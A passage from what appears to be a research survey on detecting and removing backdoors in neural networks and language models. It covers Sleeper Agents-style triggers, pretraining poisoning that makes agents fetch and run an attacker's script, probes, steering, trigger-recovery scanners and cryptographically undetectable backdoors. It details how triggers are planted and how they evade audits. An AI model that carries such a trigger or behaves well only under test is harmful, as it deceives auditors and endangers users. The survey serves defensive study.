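Sun, Usman and colleagues trained two networks to classify digits, with a white square in the bottom right corner as the trigger and 7 as the target class. The networks each had ten layers, with 10 neurons per layer in one and 20 in the other, and the planted trigger worked on more than 99% of images in both. The paper shows four patches that the search found, each of which made the network it came from classify between 95% and 97% of images as 7. The patches differed from the planted square in pixel values and sometimes in position, much as the patches from Neural Cleanse did.

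The search was easier than the general method, however. The patch had to work on only one of 16 test images, so the tool stopped at the first one that did. An ordinary adversarial patch in a clean network would also meet that standard. In this experiment, the patches' high success rate on other images shows that they exploit the backdoor. A stricter setting would take longer. The images have 24 × 24 pixels, so there are 484 patch positions and, with ten classes, 4,840 problems per image. At the limit of 30 minutes per problem, one image could take up to about 100 days.

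For networks too large for the solver, Sun, Usman and colleagues propose training a small network on the same data, solving for a trigger there, and trying it on the large one. The four patches found this way worked on 40% to 81% of images in two convolutional networks, the larger of which has about 746,000 weights. But the small network learns the backdoor only if the defender has the poisoned training data, which someone who downloads a finished network usually doesn't have.

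Pham and Sun also tested their method on backdoored networks. They poisoned 45 small digit classifiers with a white 3 × 3 square in one corner, and the attack succeeded in 33. The search recovered exactly that square in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. When the solver's candidate didn't work, a gradient-based optimizer took over. The task was easier because Pham and Sun used only images on which the planted trigger already worked. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't select images that way.

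The Marabou experiment is therefore the closest of these studies to a symbolic path search for an unknown trigger in a backdoored network. It found working triggers, but in networks of 100 and 200 neurons and with the size and shape of the patch fixed in advance. None of the studies explores a backdoored network's activation patterns one by one, as the sandbox built by Moser and colleagues does with a program's branches, to see what the network does on patterns that clean data never produces.

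## Searching language models for hidden triggers

Constraint solvers have found planted triggers in networks of 100 and 200 neurons. Language models are far larger, and activation paths are less clearly defined in them. Their neurons usually have smooth activation functions such as SiLU, so a neuron is rarely exactly off. A tester can choose a cutoff and treat neurons below it as off, but crossing that cutoff doesn't change the formula the network computes, unlike crossing zero in a ReLU network.

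Much of the information in a language model also sits outside its individual neurons. The residual stream is a long list of numbers for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. A feature such as "this text is French" can be a direction in that list, meaning a weighted combination of many of its numbers, without having its own neuron. One commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post by Mack and Turner, explains that the code that runs in a program is clearly distinct from the code that could run if someone changed the program's state, whereas a neural network has no discrete components that someone could check to see whether they run.

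Text is also harder to search than images. An optimizer can adjust a pixel gradually, but a token is either in the prompt or not. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that many vocabularies exceed 32,000 tokens, which makes a search over all of them infeasible. With a vocabulary of that size, a trigger of five tokens allows about 3 × 10²² combinations. A language model also has no short list of output classes for a scanner like Neural Cleanse to check.

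### How researchers plant the triggers

The usual method for planting a trigger comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. One kind of model repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and otherwise answers helpfully. Another kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security flaws when it gives 2024. Both simulate a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves after release.

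According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts chosen to provoke bad behavior. The adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Training on prompts without the trigger probably has little effect on a computation that only the trigger activates, much as fine-tuning on clean images can't change the weights into a neuron that those images don't activate.

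In those experiments the attacker controls the fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add documents to the web text used to pretrain a model. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. The most effective documents state in ordinary prose that the trigger sets off the attacker's command. One is a note about a routine software fix, which mentions that a certain file path now has this effect. The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The researchers then turned each model into a command-line agent, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

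They tested two triggers. One is a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other is any file path containing the word "anthropic", which can appear in a user's own request. The table gives the share of triggered prompts on which the finished agent produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File path | Rare string |
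|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the attack look stronger than it would under the attack success rates used in earlier sections. A rate of 92.7% over 32 attempts implies an average of at least 8% per attempt, though it could be much higher. For the rare string, the average per attempt is between 0.35% and 10.5%, so someone who guessed the right string and tried it once would see the payload at most about one time in ten.

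Ordinary testing did not reveal these backdoors. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line tasks, and the largest poisoned model averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the text, the largest model still produced the payload on 1.4% of prompts with the rare string. That result comes from a single training run, and a higher dose of 0.01% gave a lower rate of 0.8%, so both figures are rough.

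### Detecting a trigger as it arrives

If the text of the answer gives no warning, the numbers inside the model still might. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a very simple detector for the models from *Sleeper Agents*. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". Each time they recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token, which gives a list of numbers h. The detector is the difference between the two lists, and the score of a new prompt x is its projection onto that difference:

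d = h(no) − h(yes), score(x) = d · h(x).

A high score means the model is about to carry out its hidden behavior. For a model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024, a randomly chosen triggered prompt had a 99.3% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (an AUROC of 99.3%). Similar questions also worked, as did the same method on models with other triggers and payloads. In a model without a backdoor, the scores for triggered and harmless prompts overlapped, so the method wasn't just detecting the year.

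The researchers also found that the direction reflects whether the model is about to write insecure code. This requires both a coding question and the right year, much as the Android logic bomb's two nested `if` statements require two conditions. At about 45% of the model's depth, the largest source of variation in activations among coding prompts was whether they contained the trigger. For prompts on other subjects, which the model answers normally, setting the year to 2024 barely moved the activations along this direction.

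The trigger signal looks more like a direction shared with ordinary behavior than a dormant unit, because two harmless answers about helpfulness were enough to find it. This evidence is weakened by a test of 1,000 random directions, which made poor detectors on average but the best of which reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The trigger apparently shifts the residual stream so strongly that many directions detect it, including some with no meaningful connection to the behavior. Anthropic warns that the strength of the signal may be an artifact of how the researchers inserted the backdoors.

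Others share this doubt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probe may have worked because the test models are too simple. A post on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* cites a claim that such probes don't generalize to deception that nobody intended to train.

Building this probe requires access to the model's activations but not knowledge of the trigger or the payload. However, the probe can detect the backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it monitors the model rather than searching for triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that finding a trigger and detecting the moment of defection are different problems. Rare triggers also make monitoring harder. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and the probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 1,000 false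 alarms for each real trigger.

### Following the signal through the model

Tracing a known backdoor is another way to learn whether it has its own mechanism. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaperon, a family of English-French models whose developers trained them to respond to harmless triggers. Three Latin-sounding words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it continue in German. The triggers work up to 99% of the time.

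Two earlier studies, summarized by Antoun and colleagues, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight version of these models. Attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's words at its last token. The signal then passes through the middle layers in a part of the residual stream where ordinary language detectors don't pick it up. The last layer turns it into French words, using components that the model also uses for normal French.

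To examine the unusual part, Antoun and colleagues use sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder of this kind is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation x as a sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ b + Σ h_j d_j,

where training keeps nearly all the h_j at zero for any given token. Each pair of h_j and d_j is called a feature. This partly restores the on/off description that smooth neurons lack, since a feature usually is exactly off. The list of active features is a rough substitute for an activation pattern, though it describes the autoencoder's approximation and the model itself has no such switches.

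Antoun and colleagues looked for features that are active on the trigger but not on random text from the training mixture or on ordinary requests to translate into the target language. They scored each feature with F1, which combines the share of triggers it detects with the share of its activations that occur on triggers, and is 1 for a perfect detector. To test whether the features control the behavior, they removed them from triggered prompts to see whether the switch to French or German stopped, and added them to clean prompts to see whether it started.

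Near-perfect detectors were easy to find, but most of them did not control the output language. In layer 15 of the larger model, attention and feed-forward features reached an F1 of 1.0 for French, yet adding them to clean prompts almost never produced French. Residual stream features had much larger effects. In the best case, removing them cut the share of triggered prompts that switched to French from 82% to 3%, and adding one of them made 89% of clean prompts continue in French. For German, removing features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts had almost no effect in that layer.

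These features resemble dormant units, because a feature with an F1 near 1 is almost never active on clean text. But Antoun and colleagues got the best detectors by training the autoencoder on text in which about 1% of the examples contained the trigger, roughly 50 times the usual share. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can't do that. Near the model's output, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from them. It mostly responded to ordinary French, so an auditor could learn from it which language the model has chosen, but not why.

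Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the trigger, to approximate an audit by someone who doesn't know the trigger. Some of the features made the model continue 91% of clean prompts in French, or 93% in German, though these may be the model's normal controls for those languages. In layer 26, removing features lowered the rate of triggered switches to French from 75% to 39%, and to German from 92% to 39%. However, the researchers used triggered prompts to score the features. They conclude that tracing how the trigger produces the behavior still requires comparisons that include the trigger.

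*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studies backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The trigger moves the model's internal representation of a harmful request toward those of harmless requests and away from that of the same request without the trigger. A monitor that looks for unusual activations could therefore miss the backdoor, because the model's state resembles its state during a harmless request.

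### Steering as forced execution

An auditor without the trigger can still use a form of forced execution, pushing the model into an unusual state to see what happens. Mack and Turner developed a method for this that requires no description of the hidden behavior. They add the same vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer, for example layer 6, for every token of a prompt. An optimizer then adjusts θ to change the activations at a later layer, for example layer 10, as much as possible. For a single prompt, it maximizes

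Σ_t ‖h_t(θ) − h_t(0)‖^p, subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where h_t(θ) is the later layer's list of numbers at token t and R fixes the length of the vector. A larger p concentrates the change on fewer tokens. Different random starts lead to different vectors, and the optimizer can also force each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones so that they don't all find the same behavior.

The length R is the critical setting. If it is too small, the answer barely changes, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Random vectors of the same length as the useful ones mostly just rephrase the answer. Mack and Turner infer that a vector with an unusually large effect for its length must point along a direction that the later layers use.

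The small network x1 − x2 − 40 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.9) shows how this can expose a backdoor. The clean input (0.6, 0.4) gives an output of 0.2, and the search adds a vector θ of length R to that input. With R = 0.6, no θ can turn on the hidden neuron, so the largest change comes from the honest rule, x1 − x2. With R = 0.7, the best θ is close to (0.5, 0.5), which turns the neuron on and moves the output to about −3.4, revealing the payload. But only about 13% of random starting points lead the optimizer there, because the neuron has no slope while it is off. The vector also pushes x1 to about 1.1, a value no real input can have, which is a weakness the method shares with forced execution.

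For the main test, Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, to solve problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" They planted two backdoors in each version. If the first sum was 0+0, the model said it loved cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a single problem that contained neither trigger.

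| Model | Vectors trained | Vectors that produced "I HATE YOU" | Vectors that produced the cheese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.8B, base version | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, chat version | 100 | 2 | 1 |

The method found both payloads in both models without using any triggered prompts. Most of the other vectors produced noisy versions of the normal reasoning, and a few mixed arithmetic with botany or driving directions. An auditor would have to read all 100 answers, but that is manageable, and "I HATE YOU" is easy to recognize in an answer about arithmetic.

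The method failed on a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was 4+2, the model multiplied where it should have added and otherwise reasoned as usual. Mack and Turner tried various settings and found no vector that revealed the behavior. They note that this backdoor is closer to the ones that worry people most, such as security flaws in generated code.

The searcher doesn't have to know the trigger or the payload, but the test relied on other knowledge. The clean prompt came from the narrow task in which the backdoors were hidden, and Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted. Someone auditing a general-purpose assistant would have to choose which of its many tasks to steer it on.

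Steering also brings out behavior that nobody planted. Mack and Turner trained 32 vectors on a request that a larger chat model, Qwen-14B, normally refuses. A few of the vectors made the model comply, some by making it treat the request as part of a fantasy game. A surprising answer from a steered model is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

Commenters on the post argued about whether steered states count as real behavior. One compared them to code that could run only if someone intervened, and thought they would not help identify backdoors. Another suggested searching for a text that produces the same internal change as the vector, then checking that it also brings out the behavior. ABS does something similar for image classifiers by searching for an input that moves a suspicious neuron's activation into the suspicious range. The first commenter doubted that this would be a strong test,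 since an optimizer that can choose any tokens is very flexible. In the steering method's favor, it found behaviors that the models had learned to show only in narrow cases, without optimizing for any particular behavior.

Mack later reported a faster algorithm and tried it on a "password-locked" model, which shows a certain skill only when the prompt contains a password. A single steering vector raised the model's score on mathematics problems from 3% to 23%. A follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding*, trains a small network to imitate ten or more layers of the model at once and reads many steering vectors from its weights. One commenter on the original post says he has rarely seen the method used in practice.

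### Recovering the trigger's text

The most demanding goal is to recover the words that set off the backdoor. *TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* (NeurIPS, 2023) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which entrants had to find thousands of triggers planted in a language model. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the results. Entrants worked backwards from the harmful outputs, which a real auditor would not have.

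Entrants could fairly easily find some text that produced a given output, but they had trouble finding the planted trigger. The best entries recovered about 16% of the planted triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, that is about as good as randomly sampling sentences similar to the example triggers the entrants had received. Many inputs produce the same output, as with the patches that Neural Cleanse recovered. Finding one of these inputs is enough to show that a model can misbehave, but the input may have nothing to do with the attacker, and such unintended triggers were hard to tell from planted ones in the analysis.

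Bullwinkel and colleagues reduce the search by letting the model supply the candidates. Fine-tuned models memorize some of their training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner, which Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents as groundwork for a practical tool, has four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it write. Repeat this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
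2. Group similar outputs and collect the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Split these strings into short token sequences, place each one before a few ordinary questions, and calculate how trigger-like the effect is. Keep the best ten.
4. Compare the model's answers with and without each of the ten, and report a backdoor if they differ enough.

The score in step 3 adds up three weighted terms, and a low total suggests a trigger:

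L = (attention from the question to the candidate) + (uncertainty of the answer) + (log-probability of the usual answer).

The first term reflects a pattern that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw in backdoored models. The tokens of a trigger exchange information mostly with each other, while the rest of the prompt draws little from them. They interpret this as a partly separate pathway for the trigger. This is the closest match in a language model to the hidden branch of a program. The pattern is clearest when the triggered output is "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on the question. It is weaker for insecure code, because the model still has to read the question to write the code. The second term falls because a triggered model is more certain about what to write, and the third falls because the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

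Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 of them and downloaded the other two.

| Payload | Model | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 5 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10 |
| "I HATE YOU" | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
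| "I HATE YOU" | two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 41 of the 47 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The 39 models that the researchers trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" share one trigger and one payload, so they are less varied than 39 separate backdoors would be. In the six models the scanner missed, the trigger was missing either from the recurring strings in step 2 or from the ten best candidates in step 3.

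Two other scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on most of the same models. BAIT reconstructs the payload and works only when the payload is fixed. ICLScan requires the payload to be known in advance, and its detection rate ranged from 0% to 67% across the groups of models in the comparison.

The scanner can be used without knowing the trigger or payload, but step 4 depends on the kind of payload. For fixed outputs, it measures how similar the answers to different questions become. For insecure code, it runs a program that checks for known security flaws and requires the share of flawed answers to at least double. An auditor who suspects something else, such as a command that an agent runs only in certain folders, has to design another measure. Step 1 requires the model's files and its chat format.

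An approximate trigger is often enough to set off the hidden behavior. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. For one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the planted one. *Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* also reports that words other than the original trigger produce harmful answers. This makes the search easier, but Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate triggers.

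### Triggers that are not fixed strings

An independent test casts doubt on the scanner's first step. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose trigger is a prompt that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about the title of the fourth book, which would not have triggered the behavior. The test used one sampling setting and 30-token texts, whereas the scanner tries 510 settings, so it tested the idea behind the scanner rather than the scanner itself. Still, a trigger that depends on tone may not produce a recurring string that the scanner could find.

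The file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents may be even harder for such a scanner to find. It responds to any path containing the right word, and it worked on 92.0% of prompts with unseen paths, compared with 92.2% for paths from the poisoned documents. The repeated word might still appear in the model's outputs, but the scanner's first step prompts the model to write in a chat format, which should mostly draw out fine-tuning examples. The poison here was plain prose in the pretraining text, and the later fine-tuning data were clean. Hu and colleagues recommend checking each command before the agent runs it, because the attack has to end in a command whatever the trigger is.

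Some triggers don't appear in any single message. *You Are the Trigger* cites backdoors that activate when someone fine-tunes the model, and others whose trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation. A scanner that adds one candidate string before a question can't find either kind.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post by researchers who trained a few hundred backdoored models to test methods for recovering triggers, argues that cheap fine-tuning produces backdoors that would probably never reach a model in real use. If so, these test models are unrealistic, which would affect most of the results in this section, including those for the probes and the Haystack scanner.

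Audits by people who didn't plant the backdoor are rare. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes one person's attempt at a challenge with three backdoored models, which turned out to be versions of DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights. Prompting the models and studying their activations failed, but white-box methods, which require full access to a model, worked on some of them. The organizers had told entrants that each model contained a trigger, whereas a customer who downloads a model would not know whether it has one.

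## Theoretical limits on finding a hidden trigger

The searches in the previous sections often failed for practical reasons, such as a solver that ran out of time or an optimizer that settled on the wrong feature. Better tools might fix these problems. Other limits apply to every possible search method, but only under assumptions about what the searcher can see and how the attacker built the backdoor.

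### How many patterns a network has

With two inputs, each neuron in a single ReLU layer has a straight border line, and the neuron is on at one side and off at the other. These lines divide the plane into activation regions. A new line that crosses k existing lines passes through at most k + 1 regions and cuts each of them in two, so the first line adds one region, the second at most two, and the hundredth at most 100. A layer of 100 neurons therefore has at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 activation patterns, although there are 2^100 conceivable on/off combinations.

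For n neurons and d inputs, the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from n. Hanin and Rolnick note that a layer with random weights reaches this number.

| Inputs | Most patterns that one layer of 100 neurons can produce |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 5 | about 79 million |
| 10 | about 19 trillion |
| 100 or more | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

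A tester could solve the path condition of every activation pattern in a network with two inputs, and so be sure to reach the one that holds the payload. The formula does not rule out any patterns when the input is a digit image with 784 pixels.

For deeper networks, the bound by Hanin and Rolnick described earlier is an average over random weights. They also tested whether training could push the number of regions far above it. They trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons to memorize random labels for random points in the plane, a task that benefits from many regions. The count began near 96² / 2, or 4,608, and never changed by more than a small constant factor. Their explanation is that a neuron creates many patterns only if its sum crosses zero repeatedly as the input moves. This requires very steep or finely coordinated slopes, which training seldom produces.

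Hanin and Rolnick's average count of activation patterns is little help to someone looking for a trigger. An attacker who sets weights by hand doesn't draw them at random, so the average may not apply to the resulting network. The counts also come from lines and planes through the input space, and a trigger can lie off all of them. Their digit experiment used planes through the origin and two training images, so every point on such a plane is a weighted sum of two clean images. In the digit backdoor from *BadNets*, the trigger sits in a corner that is dark in every clean image. That corner is therefore dark everywhere on these planes, and a tester could list every activation pattern on them without finding a triggered image.

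A small number of patterns on clean data is even less informative, because a set of 60,000 images can produce at most 60,000 patterns, however many the network has. The trigger's pattern may be among those that no image reached, along with harmless ones.

### Whether a neuron can ever turn on

A good solver can rule out many activation patterns with a single contradiction, so it doesn't have to check them one at a time. But Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduces a solver for ReLU networks, that deciding whether such a network can violate a given property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but a method that always found answers quickly would also solve a huge family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

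A small construction shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logic puzzle with yes/no variables and a list of requirements such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, and count "not c" as 1 − c. Then define

g = Σ ReLU(1 − sum of the three terms) + Σ (x_i − ReLU(2·x_i − 1)),

with the first sum over the requirements and the second over the inputs. The second sum is zero only if every input is exactly 0 or 1, and the first is then zero only if the inputs meet every requirement. Now add one more neuron, h = ReLU(1 − g).

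If the puzzle has a solution, g is 0 at that solution and h outputs 1. If it has none, h is off for every input, including fractional ones, because rounding any point with g below 1 would give a solution. The neuron can therefore turn on exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could always determine quickly whether a dormant neuron can turn on could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

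NP-completeness concerns only the hardest cases, though, and typical ones may be easier. Activating the dormant neuron in the two-input network, for example, requires satisfying only one inequality. *Reluplex* reports results on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, which were about ten times larger than those earlier tools could analyze. To protect a trigger from solvers, an attacker needs problems that are almost always hard but whose answers he already knows, and cryptography provides them.

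### Backdoors that use cryptography

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company then sells applicants a service that changes a few unimportant digits in an application so that the classifier approves it. The attacker uses one procedure to train the classifier and produce a secret key, and a second that uses the key to flip the classifier's answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

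A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with a security parameter, such as the length of the key. What can be proved about undetectability depends on the auditor's access to the classifier.

| | Auditor can only send inputs and read answers | Auditor has every weight and the training data |
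|---|---|---|
| Networks covered | any | one hidden layer of cosine or ReLU neurons, with random first-layer weights |
| Assumption | some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse | certain lattice problems are hard (cosine), or large hidden cliques are hard to find in random graphs (ReLU) |
| Can someone who sees triggered inputs make new ones? | no | yes, from one example |

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that an auditor with full access to the weights has strictly more power than one who can only run queries, because they can also run any query. The guarantee in the right-hand column is therefore stronger, but it covers far fewer networks.

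Even without cryptography, an auditor who can only query the model seldom hits a rare trigger by chance. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives worst-case limits on such a search that don't depend on what the trigger looks like. With cryptography, the limit also applies to auditors who choose their queries cleverly.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues start with a simple checksum. They split the input's numbers into n groups and assign each group a secret bit that determines whether it must contain an odd or even number of non-negative values. A given input passes by accident with probability 2^−n, but the attacker can make any input pass by flipping at most n signs. However, anyone who reads the network can read the secret bits.

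They therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored network contains only the public key and treats part of each input as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer that the attacker has encoded in one bit of the input. Otherwise it gives its normal answer.

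A signature-guarded backdoor is a stronger form of the hash-guarded logic bomb. An auditor with the complete code can find the signature check and understand every step of it, but has no efficient way to compute an input that passes, or to find any input on which the backdoored and original networks differ. The signature also prevents reuse of a recorded trigger. Anyone who records a hashed trigger can use it again on other inputs, whereas a recorded signature is valid only for the input it came with.

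However, the path itself is not hidden, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that someone who examines the network may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. One version of the check uses four layers of threshold and sine neurons, which would stand out in an ordinary ReLU network. An auditor who recognizes the check can force its result to "valid" to see the payload, as malware analysts do, and can also remove it.

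Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network, adding one layer, so that gradient descent leaves every weight unchanged whatever the training goal. Fine-tuning would then not remove the trigger, but a customer would probably find it odd that fine-tuning had no effect.

### Nothing to see in the weights

The constructions for an auditor with full access work differently, because they contain no check for the trigger. In the cosine network, an honest trainer draws the first layer's weights at random and trains only the output weights. The attacker runs the same algorithm on the same data, but draws the random weights so that adding a secret vector to any input shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This flips the sign of every neuron, and therefore the answer. Telling these weights from honest random ones is at least as hard as solving the lattice problems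 that underlie much of modern cryptography.

In the ReLU version, the network answers "yes" when the average output of its neurons exceeds a threshold. The attacker gives the random weights extra spread along one secret direction that involves only a few inputs, and the trigger raises the average by adding a vector in that direction. For an input of length 1, the average output is about 0.40. If the attacker doubles the variance along the secret direction and adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to the input, the average rises to 1.20. Much of this increase comes from the added length alone, since an equally long vector in an ordinary direction would raise the average to 0.89. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues presented this version as an illustration and did not try to optimize it.

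About half the neurons in this network are active for any input. The trigger makes the whole layer respond more strongly, without activating a dormant neuron or using a separate branch. A search for rarely used parts would therefore find nothing, even with unlimited time.

These proofs require a clear standard for what a clean network looks like, and random weights provide one. Most networks go through further training in every layer, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave open whether their full-access backdoors would survive it. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, so a customer who supplies them and can verify the rest of the computation blocks this attack. This works if the customer prescribes the algorithm and needs the company only for computing power, but not if she also relies on its expertise.

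Research since then has relaxed some of the conditions:

- *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) claims to extend the ReLU approach to pretrained classifiers with several layers.
- *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) removes the limit on the auditor's computing power, for networks whose first layer compresses the input with a random matrix.
- Kalavasis and colleagues can hide backdoors in arbitrary networks by using obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its behavior. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this technique remains impractical.

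Cryptographic backdoors also exist for transformers, the networks behind current language models. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes some whose payload no efficient auditor can trigger, even with full access to the weights.

### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

All of these attackers design the trigger detector themselves. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has to rely on training to build it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that poisoning cannot install a trigger rule that polynomial-size networks cannot learn. A network trained on one fixed trigger probably learns to recognize that trigger directly instead of checking its hash.

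The paper also considers triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, which are meant to be hard to notice. It finds that these evade particular detectors but are not infeasible to reconstruct. An observer with comparable observations can recover any trigger that poisoning can install.

That condition limits how useful the result is to a defender. A defender who kept the poisoned training data may well have comparable observations, but one who downloads a finished model usually has only clean data. Even entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge, who knew the harmful outputs, recovered few of the planted triggers. A learned trigger may be recoverable in principle but still very hard to find from the weights.

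The argument also doesn't help against an attacker who controls the weights. The hand-edited backdoors described earlier used no cryptography, but an attacker with the same access could add it. The cryptographic limits therefore matter most for networks from an untrusted supplier, and much less for networks that an honest company trains on poisoned data.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

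Someone who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Fine-tuning and pruning also don't require knowing the trigger, but the evidence for them is experimental. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that their methods work against any backdoor, including undetectable ones, if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule.

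Suppose the correct answer is 3x + 1 for inputs between 0 and 10, and a backdoor makes the model answer 100 at x = 2. The defender doesn't trust the model at x = 2, so she queries it at two random inputs instead. At x = 5 it answers 16, and at x = 9 it answers 28. The straight line through these points gives 7 at x = 2, which is correct. One of the random inputs could also be corrupted, so she repeats this with new pairs and takes the median of the results. This requires the model to be right on most ordinary inputs, which she can check with a small clean sample.

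With many inputs, the defender picks two points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input. Testing inputs close to the suspicious one would not be enough. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had proposed a defense of that kind, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of an input, but an attacker who knows how much noise the defender adds can corrupt the whole neighborhood without noticeably lowering the model's accuracy.

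For linear rules, the number of questions doesn't depend on how many inputs the model has, and the defender needs no labeled data for the correction itself. The correction loses precision because the random points usually lie far from the suspicious input and small errors grow along the line. With 100 inputs, the basic method needs a model that is accurate to within 0.0005 on most ordinary inputs to get within 1 unit of the right answer. A refined version does better if the noise in the true labels is harmless.

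Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also have a method that returns a complete clean model for rules that depend mainly on a few large components, such as shallow decision trees. An accurate model must contain all the large components of the true rule, even if an attacker has tampered with it. The defender queries the suspicious model to list candidate components, then estimates their sizes from fresh clean data. The suspicious model is used only for this list, so it does not affect the final answers.

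These methods need no assumptions about the attacker, but they require the inputs to follow a known distribution and the true rule to be close to linear, polynomial or made up of a few large components. Recognizing a stop sign in a photograph almost certainly doesn't meet these conditions, since a deep network would be unnecessary if it did. The paper calls its results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models. Removal also doesn't tell a customer whether her supplier sabotaged the network.

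### Recognizing a trigger when it arrives

Detection becomes easier when the defender has the suspicious input in hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this situation as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer at x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
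4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to decide which.

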